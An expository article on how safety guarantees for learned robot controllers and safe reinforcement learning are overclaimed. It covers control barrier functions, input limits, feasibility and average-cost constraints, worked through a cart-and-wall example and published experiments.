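# Overclaimed safety guarantees in learned control and safe reinforcement learning papers

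## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller has to state

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's condition and decides what the motors or brakes should do next. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations of motion, but a learned controller, or policy, gets its behaviour from data. It is usually a neural network that learns by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Learned policies can control machines that are very hard to control with hand-written rules, but ordinary training does not make them safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) has a table of the main families of methods and the guarantees each can deliver. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model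 of the machine, is "none intrinsic".

Researchers try to add safety guarantees to learned controllers, and their papers describe the results as "safe", "certified" or "provably safe". The evidence for these claims may be a theorem about a set of equations, a computer check of the network, or a few hundred simulated runs without a crash, and these support very different conclusions about a robot. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure that researchers put into the problem when they formalise it. Readers need to find those assumptions to judge a guarantee, and it helps to have seen one written out in full.

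### The closed loop

Most of the theory concerns systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The input u is the controller's command, which must lie in U, the set of inputs the actuators can deliver (the input bounds). The drift f(x) is the motion when the input is zero, and g(x) describes how the input affects the state. A policy π picks u = π(x), which turns the equation into dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)π(x). This equation describes the closed loop, which is the controller and the physical system running together. Safety is a property of the closed loop, since the same network can be harmless on a slow cart and dangerous on a fast one.

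*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety relative to a set C of states, described by a function h. A state x is in C when h(x) ≥ 0, and on the boundary of C when h(x) = 0. The system is safe with respect to C when C is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory of the closed loop that starts in C stays in C. This definition is demanding because it covers every starting state in C, including those on the boundary.

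### A cart and a wall

An example is a cart on a straight track with a wall at position p = 0. The state is (p, v), where v is the velocity, negative towards the wall. The input u is the acceleration, limited to 1 m/s² in either direction, so dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u and |u| ≤ 1. Kim (2026) uses the same system in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a critical tutorial on robot safety claims.

Suppose the cart is moving towards the wall. The best it can do is brake fully, u = 1. Its velocity is then v + t after t seconds, so it stops at t = |v|. Its position along the way is p + vt + t²/2, which at the stopping time equals p − v²/2. No other allowed input keeps the cart further from the wall at any moment before that. The cart can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

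p ≥ v²/2 for v < 0,

and when v ≥ 0 it only needs p ≥ 0.

When the cart is at p = 1 with v = −2, it is one metre from the wall, so a collision check at that instant will pass. But it needs v²/2 = 2 metres to stop. Under full braking its position is 1 − 2t + t²/2, so it hits the wall after about 0.59 seconds, still moving at about 1.4 metres per second. The general name for such a state is an inevitable collision state, meaning that every path the vehicle can physically follow from it ends in a forbidden place. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the term for aircraft flying near mountainsides. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats such states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

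Kim simulated a robot with inertia among ten round obstacles and required only that its predicted position be clear of them two time steps (0.02 seconds) ahead. The robot collided in 87 to 93 of every 100 trials, depending on the speed limit. A robot without inertia, which can stop instantly, had no collisions under the corresponding one-step rule.

### The barrier condition and the theorem behind it

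For the cart, a few lines of algebra give the set of states from which it can still stop. For most robots nobody can do that algebra, and control barrier functions (CBFs) are a way to prove forward invariance without computing every trajectory. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the form now in general use. A continuously differentiable function h is a CBF on a region D if, at every x in D,

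sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

L_f h is the rate of change of h due to the drift and L_g h·u is the rate due to the input, so the bracket is dh/dt. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The inequality requires that, at every state, some allowed input keeps h from falling faster than α(h). So h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where it is large, but may not fall at all at the boundary, where α(h) is zero. With α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ, any trajectory that obeys the inequality has h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Earlier work required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which stops the system from ever moving closer to the boundary.

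The invariance theorem, as Ames and colleagues give it in the 2019 tutorial and Kim restates it, has these hypotheses:

- f and g are locally Lipschitz, meaning that over any small region their values change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x.
- C is the set where h ≥ 0, and the gradient of h is non-zero at every point where h = 0.
- The CBF condition holds at every state of a region D that contains C, under the true input bounds.
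- The controller that actually runs is locally Lipschitz and, at every state in D, picks an allowed input that satisfies the inequality.

Then C is forward invariant.

The guarantee can fail without the gradient hypothesis, which the 2016 paper did not state explicitly, although its proof relies on it. For example, if a single number x obeys dx/dt = −1 and h = x³, then C is the set x ≥ 0. On C, dh/dt = −3x², which equals −α(h) for α(h) = 3h^(2/3). The inequality holds everywhere in C, but x still leaves C through zero because the gradient of h vanishes there.

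The third hypothesis is usually the hardest to prove. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) notes that the standard theorem assumes that a suitable input exists. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes checking whether a function is a CBF as "notoriously challenging" for nonlinear systems with tight input bounds. h is only a candidate barrier until someone proves that the condition holds on the claimed set.

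The proof for the cart is short. Ames and colleagues (2019) construct h for systems with limited actuators by choosing an emergency manoeuvre and letting h(x) be the smallest safety margin the system would have if it carried out the manoeuvre from x. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is distance to the wall, then h = p − v²/2 when v < 0 and h = p otherwise. This function is continuously differentiable and its gradient is never zero. When v < 0, dh/dt = v(1 − u), which is zero at u = 1 and negative for any weaker braking. When v ≥ 0, dh/dt = v. Some allowed input therefore always keeps h from falling, so the condition holds on all of C. It fails outside C, as it should. The lost cart at p = 1, v = −2, for example, has h = −1, and no allowed input can raise h before the crash.

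### From a condition to a safety filter

A CBF does not say how to drive the cart. Its usual job is inside a safety filter, a component that changes a controller's proposed input as little as possible so that a safety condition holds. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) breaks a filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that judges each proposed action, and a rule for stepping in. In the CBF version a small optimisation does all of this at once. Given the learned policy's proposal π(x), the filter solves

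minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² over u in U, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that fast numerical methods can solve such programs in real time, which is a large part of the programs' appeal. The policy can be any network, since the filter uses only its output.

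On the cart, with α(h) = h, the constraint for v < 0 becomes u ≥ 1 − h/|v|. Suppose the policy always accelerates towards the wall (u = −1) and the cart is moving at v = −2. At six metres from the wall, h = 4 and the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. At three metres, h = 1 and the filter replaces −1 with 0.5, which is moderate braking. At two metres, h = 0 and the filter brakes fully. At one metre, the constraint requires u ≥ 1.5, which the cart cannot deliver. Ames and colleagues (2019) write the basic program for inputs of any size, so it would return 1.5. Guerrier and colleagues restrict u to U, so the program has no solution. A cart that starts at one metre hits the wall in either case, because it needs two metres to stop.

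The cart also shows why the theorem has a Lipschitz hypothesis. Suppose the cart is at rest against the wall, with p = 0 and v = 0, so h = 0. Here dh/dt = v = 0 for every input, so every input satisfies the constraint, and the filter passes on the policy's u = −1, which pushes the cart into the wall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the filter's output jumps at this state and so isn't Lipschitz. At nearby boundary states where the cart is still moving slowly forward, the filter requires u = 1. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) defines a CBF with a strict inequality, which helps to rule out such jumps, and this h fails that definition at exactly this state. Starting from any state with h > 0 avoids the problem.

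### Hard, probabilistic and soft guarantees

Forward invariance is the strongest kind of guarantee, and much of the work in safe reinforcement learning seeks a weaker one. Brunke and colleagues sort the field into three levels of safety. They write each safety requirement as a constraint c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where w is random noise acting on the system. A hard guarantee means the inequality holds at every time step from 0 to N, and a probabilistic guarantee means it holds with probability at least p at each step. A soft constraint enters training as a penalty or an average, so a policy can trade it against reward. This encourages safety but doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe. Average-cost limits, which are common in reinforcement learning, are soft constraints.

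A per-step probability can be misleading. If violations at different steps were independent, a 99% per-step guarantee would ensure only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same three classes but call a method provably safe only if its hard guarantee holds during training as well as in operation. They therefore exclude work that verifies a policy only after it has learned. They also see uses for the weaker classes. Soft methods need no explicit model of the machine, which makes them attractive where a mistake does little damage, and probabilistic methods make sense when no one can firmly bound the errors and disturbances.

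One system can combine hard and soft constraints. In the quadratic program of Ames and colleagues (2016), safety is a hard constraint and performance a soft one, so the car slows below its cruising speed when it must to keep its following distance. "Hard" describes only how strictly a constraint holds under the assumptions, so a hard guarantee for an idealised cart may be less informative about a real cart than a 99% guarantee obtained for the real one.

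### The parts of a complete claim

The safety claim for the filtered cart is that it never reaches the wall. The table lists everything this claim depends on.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Starting states | every state with h > 0 |
| Time horizon | all future time |
| Model and disturbances | dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, no disturbance |
| Input bounds | \|u\| ≤ 1 |
| Policy as deployed | a locally Lipschitz policy followed by the filter, acting continuously |
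| Sensing | exact values of p and v at every moment |
| Probability | none; the claim covers every run |

The claim may become false if any row changes. Starting states come first because everything else depends on them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* promises safety for a filtered system only if the system starts inside a set where the fallback policy can keep it. A guarantee also has to state what "safe" means. Krasowski and colleagues report that researchers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. That may be reasonable for a car in traffic, but readers should know about it.

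The time horizon of a guarantee matters more than it seems to. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, a guarantee may run only to the end of an episode, and the last state of a finite episode counts as safe if it meets the specification then, even when no safe action remains. The cart at p = 1, v = −2 cannot stop before the wall, but if the episode ends after half a second of full braking, it counts as safe, with the cart 12.5 centimetres from the wall and moving toward it at 1.5 metres per second. Ames and colleagues (2019) instead guarantee invariance for as long as the closed-loop equation has a solution, which is for ever in well-behaved systems.

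Safety proofs apply to a nominal model, the equations on paper. Krasowski and colleagues ask that this model be conformant, meaning that it may simplify the real system but must cover all the real system's safety-relevant behaviour, including errors and disturbances. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) calls the full set of assumptions under which a safety monitor is valid the operational design domain, including the dynamics, the set of disturbances and the perception system. If the cart's track slopes gently, so that gravity pulls it towards the wall with an acceleration of 0.2, the stopping distance from speed 2 grows from 2 metres to 2.5, and a certificate for the flat track is wrong when the cart is between 2 and 2.5 metres from the wall at that speed. In an experiment by Alan and colleagues, a full-size truck with a barrier-based controller violated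 its safe distance because the real brakes behaved differently from the model.

A safety guarantee is just as sensitive to the input bound. With a limit of 2 instead of 1, the stopping condition becomes p ≥ v²/4, and a cart at p = 1, v = −2 can just stop in time. A proof that assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones would certify that state as safe, even though the real cart could not stop in time.

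"Policy as deployed" means the controller that runs, including its filter and update rate. Kim advises authors to state whether their claim applies to continuous time or to a controller that acts at intervals. For example, a supervisor might check the stopping condition ten times a second and let the cart coast whenever the check passes. The check passes at p = 2.1 and v = −2, but a tenth of a second later the cart is at 1.9 metres and nothing can stop it in time.

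A sensor that reads 20 centimetres too long does the same harm, and researchers are mostly open about which sensing problems they leave out. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state and set aside the problem of estimating it. Krasowski and colleagues assume a fully observable state with bounded precision. A robot that estimates its position from camera images does not automatically satisfy either assumption.

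A probabilistic safety guarantee has to state what the probability is taken over. "Safe with 99% probability" over random starting states can describe a cart that hits the wall every time from one start in a hundred. That is ruled out if the 99% is over random disturbances and holds for each starting state separately. If the probability is over the training data, it measures how often the training procedure produces a safe policy, which doesn't establish that the policy now on the robot is safe.

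An overclaim is a mismatch between what a paper claims and what it shows for at least one of these parts. A narrow result is not an overclaim if the paper states how narrow it is. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) promises "hard safety guarantees" and reports "100% safety" in experiments with a unicycle model and a ten-dimensional quadrotor. Its limitations paragraph states that the formal guarantees need a deterministic model of a particular form or a differentiable simulator, so the claim matches the evidence, at least about the model. Someone who cited the paper as proof that a real quadrotor is safe in gusty wind would be making the overclaim themselves.

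## Theorems that assume the safe controller they are meant to provide

The invariance theorem guarantees safety only if h is a CBF, and Kim's review is largely about papers that don't prove that it is. To show the problem, Kim gives a deliberately empty theorem. It assumes that some policy keeps every trajectory that starts in C inside C, and concludes that C is forward invariant under that policy. The proof takes one line because the assumption is the definition of forward invariance.

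The same circular reasoning can appear less obviously in CBF papers. Suppose a paper begins with "let h be a CBF", builds a filter around h and concludes that the robot is safe. The definition of a CBF already requires a suitable input at every state, so the paper assumes that safe inputs exist and then concludes that the robot can use them. The logic is valid, but nobody has shown that the h used on the robot is a CBF. Kim's review explains this problem and calls it a recurring failure, but doesn't name or count the papers involved, so it doesn't establish how common the mistake is.

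Chen, Jankovic and colleagues gave this warning before the review did. They wrote in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) that researchers sometimes overlook the construction of the CBF, and that a filter that works well in the test cases carries no guarantee for any other case. Aaron Ames, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the standard tutorial on the theorem.

### Candidate and valid barriers

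Chen and colleagues call h a candidate if it is non-negative on the starting states and negative on the dangerous ones. A valid CBF also satisfies the derivative condition under the real input bounds, at every state where h ≥ 0. Any formula for the distance to an obstacle meets the sign condition, but the derivative condition is much harder to meet because it depends on the robot's momentum and the strength of its motors.

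For the cart and the wall, the obvious candidate is h = p, the distance to the wall. Its derivative is dh/dt = v, which does not contain the input u. The filter's constraint becomes v ≥ −α(p), and no command can change whether it holds at the present instant. The filter therefore passes every command, including full acceleration towards the wall, whenever the constraint holds, and has no solution otherwise.

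No filter can keep the cart within p ≥ 0 from every starting state in that set, because some of those states violate the cart's stopping condition. For example, a cart at p = 0 with v = −1 is in the set but about to leave it. In Kim's version of the example, the cart is touching the wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. Assuming that a safe controller exists for p ≥ 0 means classifying that cart as safe.

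The usual repair for the missing input is to differentiate again until u appears. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give the general form. For the cart, with the same gain a at both stages, the filter keeps p and v + ap non-negative by requiring

u ≥ −2av − a²p.

The filter can now act, but the cart's maximum braking force is unchanged. With a = 1, p = 4 and v = −4, both quantities are non-negative, yet the constraint requires u ≥ 4 and the cart can deliver only 1. It needs eight metres to stop, but only four are available.

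A speed limit can make the condition provable. If the cart never moves faster than V, the most braking the constraint can require on this set is aV, so the cart can always comply when aV ≤ 1. Kim describes the same trade-off in general terms. A high gain lets a robot approach an obstacle quickly and brake late, which takes more force, while a low gain makes the constraint easier to satisfy but keeps the robot farther away than safety requires. Choosing a gain because it worked well in simulation does not verify any such inequality.

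### Braking harder than the brakes allow

The most serious shortcut is to prove the condition for inputs of any size and then run the controller on a machine whose inputs are limited. Agrawal and Panagou (2021) give a small example in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*. The system is dx/dt = x + u and the safe set is x ≤ 2. If u can take any value, u = −2 holds x at the boundary. But if |u| ≤ 1, x grows there at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does. The controller can keep x from growing only when x ≤ 1, so from any starting point above 1 in the supposedly safe set, x eventually exceeds 2.

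Agrawal and Panagou found the same failure in a simulated car that, at speed v, must keep a distance d ≥ 1.8v behind another car moving at constant speed, with braking limited to 0.25 g. Ignoring friction, if the car is closing at more than about 4.4 metres per second when it reaches the boundary d = 1.8v, even full braking cannot stop the margin d − 1.8v from shrinking. They ran a standard CBF program that ignores the braking limit and clipped its output to what the brakes could deliver. The clipped controller started braking at 5.0 seconds, hit the limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set. A controller designed around the limit started braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed in the safe set.

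Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, apply the same car-following rule to a car with unknown friction, and their wording makes the input bound easy to overlook. Their theorem assumes that the function is an "adaptive control barrier function", which by definition requires a suitable input within the allowed set. In the cruise-control example, they add slack variables that let the car exceed its acceleration limits, and describe them as relaxations "to ensure its feasibility, while safety is ensured". This is defensible because they introduce the limits for passenger comfort and the car is assumed to be able to brake as hard as the controller commands. The example does not establish safety for a car that physically cannot brake beyond the limit. They do justify a different hypothesis. Their condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, and they prove with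 a counterexample that the usual weaker condition would let the state leave the safe set.

Learned models bring the same problem. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that several methods learn dh/dt from data and promise safety with high probability while ignoring input limits. The paper gives a test that every candidate h must pass first: at each point on the boundary of the safe set, some allowed input must make dh/dt non-negative. Because α(0) = 0, no choice of α can fix a candidate that fails this test anywhere on the boundary.

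### Feasible now, infeasible later

When a filter's optimisation has no solution, the controller has no defined output and the safety argument no longer holds. A guarantee therefore requires recursive feasibility, meaning that a solution exists now and at every later time. Kim writes that researchers frequently neglect this requirement. A full proof of the CBF condition on C, with a suitable controller, establishes recursive feasibility because the filter keeps the state where solutions exist. Finding solutions along a few simulated trajectories is not enough to establish it.

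Some methods keep the program solvable by loosening the constraint online, multiplying α by whatever factor is necessary. This always works inside the safe set, where h is positive, but scaling has no effect at the boundary because α(0) = 0. Suppose the cart has h = p and the constraint v ≥ −ωp, and the program may choose ω. At p = 1 and v = −2, ω = 2 satisfies the constraint. After half a second of full braking, the cart is at p = 0.125 with v = −1.5, and ω = 12 satisfies it, so the program remains solvable until the cart hits the wall.

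Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit of 15 newton-metres and a barrier that is valid only without the limit. Using an offline check, they found that a controller could hold the pendulum in a slightly smaller set, h ≥ 0.005. From starting points inside that smaller set, a filter that adapted the gain online let the pendulum leave it, and sometimes the original candidate set too. Their own filter kept the pendulum inside the smaller set. The computation required for the offline check grows exponentially with the number of states and inputs.

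### Several constraints and one controller

Most robots must avoid more than one thing, and each adds an inequality to the filter. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) points out that a separate proof for each barrier does not guarantee that a single input satisfies every inequality. Suppose the cart needs u ≥ 0.8 to miss the wall and u ≤ 0.3 to keep a vehicle behind from hitting it. The brakes can satisfy either constraint alone, but not both.

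*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) explicitly describes permanent feasibility as the "core assumption" behind guarantees with several constraints, and as difficult to check in general. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions for joint feasibility that let engineers design each barrier separately if they assume less control authority than the machine has. However, the paper notes that an optimisation-based controller may still reach points where it has no solution. Kim suspects that competing constraints contributed to collisions in a crowd simulation where a filter was running.

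Cohen and colleagues prove compatibility for a useful special case, in which each of several outputs must stay between a lower and an upper limit and the inputs can steer the outputs independently. The two limits on an output cannot conflict as long as the upper is above the lower, and independent steering keeps the outputs from interfering with each other. The paper states that the proof assumes unlimited inputs.

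The theorem also needs the controller to be locally Lipschitz, so that the closed-loop equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the CBF condition guarantees only that an admissible input exists at each state, and that assembling these inputs into a continuous controller is a further step. The cart at rest against the wall showed what a jump in the filter's output can do. Kim warns that, in practice, jumps can appear when the solver switches between active constraints, when constraints become degenerate, or because of numerical tolerances. Cohen and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that their controller is locally Lipschitz.

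### Robots that are safe when they do nothing

These gaps may not show up in an experiment if the test robot is easy enough to keep safe. Kim calls a system passively safe with respect to C if C is forward invariant when the input is zero. If zero is an allowed input, a controller that always outputs zero keeps such a system safe, and proving this doesn't require a barrier function.

The standard example is the single integrator, dx/dt = u, in which the controller sets the velocity directly, so the robot stops instantly when u = 0. Researchers often model robot arms the same way. A real arm has inertia and responds to torques, but many systems have a fast inner controller that tracks commanded joint velocities, so researchers use the kinematic model dq/dt = u, where q is the list of joint angles. Chen and colleagues observe that controlling velocity directly amounts to infinite actuation,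 since changing velocity instantaneously takes infinite force. Even these systems are hard to keep safe around moving obstacles, because standing still no longer guarantees safety.

Kim's obstacle simulation tested robots with and without inertia. The robot with inertia was a double integrator, the two-dimensional version of the cart. The robots without inertia were a single integrator and a three-joint kinematic arm. Neither of these two had a collision or an infeasible program in 100 random trials per setting, either with a CBF filter at every gain from 1 to 5 or with the naive rule that checks only the next predicted position. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a sound certificate from a crude distance check on these two systems.

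The naive rule's collision rate of 87% to 93% on the double integrator has a simple cause. The robot could brake at 5 m/s², so from 1 m/s, the lowest of the speed limits, it needed ten centimetres to stop. The two time steps that the rule looked ahead cover only two centimetres at that speed. The CBF filter, in its twice-differentiated form, gave these collision rates:

| Gain (both stages) | Limit 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
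|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

Every cell comes from the same formula for h and the same type of filter, so a reader can infer almost nothing from "we used a CBF" about whether this robot will crash. With gain 5 and a limit of 3 m/s, 82 trials ended in collisions but only two had an infeasible program, so at least 80 robots crashed without any warning from the solver. Kim also cautions that zero collisions in 100 trials do not prove a tuning valid, although a collision does show that it is invalid for the conditions tested.

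These results explain why one pattern that Kim describes is misleading. A paper states its theory for general systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, takes distance to the obstacle as h, builds the filter and claims that the system is safe. The experiments then model the robot as a single integrator, which has no momentum, although the theory also covers robots with momentum.

### What an unproved candidate is good for

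A defender of this literature can fairly reply that the theorem is correct and that candidates are useful in engineering. Kim's results support the second point. With low gains, the filter had no collisions on a system where the naive rule failed about nine times in ten, and it didn't require computing an invariant set first. Kim also accepts a distance-based candidate as a reasonable starting point, and Chen and colleagues concede that the shortcuts might work at low speeds, where changes in velocity are small.

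Simple models also have a good defence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites work that designs barriers on single integrators or unicycles and still obtains practical guarantees for drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. An experiment with a velocity-controlled model can therefore support a claim about the real robot if someone has shown how closely the robot follows the commanded velocity and has left enough margin for the error. Without that analysis, the paper can make a claim only about the model.

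A paper that has not proved its candidate h is a CBF can still claim that if h is a CBF on C under the stated input bounds, then a suitable filter keeps the system in C. It can also report what happened in the trials, but neither statement justifies calling the robot "provably safe." *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* is a good model for the wording. It points out what the standard theorem assumes and includes the existence of a suitable input in its definition of a "valid" CBF, so a reader can see exactly what still needs proof.

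### Constructions that supply the proof

Several methods can establish the missing hypothesis, but they require more computation as the robot becomes more complex. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves a partial differential equation over the whole state space and closely approximates the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial h and proves the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Both methods usually do most of their computation before the robot moves.

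With backup barriers, more of the computation happens while the robot is running. The engineer supplies a small set of states known to be safe, such as being stopped, and a backup policy that steers the robot toward it, such as full braking. At each moment the filter simulates the backup policy over a fixed horizon. The current state is in the safe set if the simulated path avoids every danger and ends in the small set. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting optimization program always has a solution, because the backup action satisfies every constraint. The cart's valid barrier is a backup barrier built from full braking.

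Chen and colleagues timed all three methods on a lane-keeping problem with a three-state car and ran the backup method on a 16-state quadrotor.

| Method | Offline time, car | Time per control step, car | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi | 37.3 s | 0.5 ms | at most 4–5 states |
| Sum-of-squares | 3.6 s | 0.4 ms | about 8–10 states |
| Backup barrier | none | 5.0 ms | 16-state quadrotor, 33 ms per step |

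Reachability gave the largest safe set and sum-of-squares the smallest. The sum-of-squares run also replaced the sine in the car's equations with a cubic polynomial and dropped the limits on the controller's output, so its certificate applies to a slightly different car with unlimited inputs. With the backup method, a cautious backup policy yields a small safe set, although a more aggressive one almost matched reachability on this problem. The method also works poorly against adversaries, and in an aircraft-avoidance example Chen and colleagues had to assume that the other aircraft held its heading.

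*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* says the backup method "shifts rather than eliminates the difficulty", because someone still has to find a good backup policy. It proposes learning one. The learned policy needs no proof of its own, since the filter simulates it from each state and relies on it only where the simulation succeeds. The small set at the end, where a simple linear controller takes over near an equilibrium, does need a proof. The simulation also requires known dynamics.

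Agrawal and Panagou instead shrink the candidate set until the allowed inputs can keep the system inside it. They define b₁(x) as the smallest value that dh/dt + α₀(h) can take over all allowed inputs, where α₀ is a function of the same kind as α. At a boundary state with b₁ ≥ 0, even the worst allowed input cannot make h fall, so a controller that keeps b₁ non-negative also keeps h non-negative. If the inputs are too weak to keep b₁ non-negative, the designer repeats the step with b₁ in place of h. The designer must still check that the last function satisfies the CBF condition wherever all the functions are non-negative.

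For the cruise-control problem, two rounds were enough. The check searched for the state with the smallest margin and returned 2.33, where any non-negative value means that the condition holds. However, the search problem is nonconvex, and Agrawal and Panagou recommend standard nonlinear optimisation software for it. Such software can stop at a local minimum and miss a state with a smaller margin, so the result is a proof only if the solver can certify that it found the global minimum.

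In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues also tested a version of the backup method on a full-size aircraft, a modified F-16, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter simulated a level 180-degree turn as its backup and blended the pilot's commands with that manoeuvre as the margin shrank. Singletary and colleagues write in their introduction that in all tests the system "ensured the satisfaction of the prescribed safety constraints". The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the virtual fence, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They report these overshoots and explain that they had clamped the g-force command instead of constructing an invariant set. Clamping is sufficient in their simplified model, which does not include the actuator overshoot that can occur on the F-16.

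## Penalties and average-cost limits presented as hard safety

Much of safe reinforcement learning builds safety into the training objective and then runs the resulting policy, without a safety filter to check each command before the machine carries it out. In the simplest version, the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the robot crashes or breaks a barrier condition. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100 points, and a shortcut earns 2 extra points but causes a crash 1% of the time. The expected penalty is only 1 point, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 points would rule out this shortcut, but not a shortcut that earns the same 2 points and causes a crash 0.1% of the time. Kim calls such policies "safety-informed", because the penalty influences the policy without making any unsafe action unavailable.

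The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred very high safety costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Their algorithm instead works out the penalty from a cost limit that the designer sets.

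### What an average-cost limit permits

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c for each step and a limit d. The problem becomes

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and some authors drop it and add up costs over an episode of fixed length. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes CMDPs as a principled framework for specifying how an agent should behave. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making them the standard formalism for safe exploration.

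The constraint limits the average cost over starting states and over randomness in the policy and the environment. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, then d = 0.1 allows a crash in one out of ten episodes. Those crashes may all come from the same few starting states.

Ray and colleagues set the limit d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step that includes an unsafe interaction. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets this limit. So does one with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out that a CMDP can allow violations in every trajectory, and they consider it often unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as driving.

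Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step t adds 0.99ᵗ to the total, which is less than 0.1 from step 230 onwards. Therefore, a policy that crashes in every episode, but never before step 230, satisfies the limit d = 0.1.

### From an average to a single episode

Chen and colleagues call a policy safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state stays in the safe set for the whole episode. An average-cost limit can guarantee this if it is tight enough. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

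P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σ P(step t is unsafe) = E[N].

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) proves that if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, without discounting, then limiting the expected cost per episode to d = δ ensures that at most a fraction δ of episodes contain a violation. To guarantee through this result that 99% of their 1,000-step episodes were free of violations, Ray and colleagues would have needed d = 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter than the limit they used. Their limit of d = 25 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability of a violation by 25, and no probability exceeds 1.

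With discounting, a violation at the last step T adds only γᵀ to an episode's total cost, so the limit on expected cost must be lowered to δγᵀ to keep the probability of a violation at or below δ. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is far too small to estimate from a practical number of episodes.

The tightened limit can also reject good policies. A robot that enters a danger zone in one episode out of 200 and stays there for 100 steps has E[N] = 0.5. This exceeds the limit d = 0.01, even though the robot avoids the zone in 99.5% of episodes. Chen and colleagues show that for long episodes, using the tightened limit reduces reward by at most about λδ, where λ is the marginal loss of reward as the constraint tightens.

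Researchers prefer averages partly because an expected cost has the same form as an expected reward, so the same gradient-based training methods can handle both. The probability of an episode without violations has no ready-made gradient. Chen and colleagues derived one in earlier work and believe it was the first.

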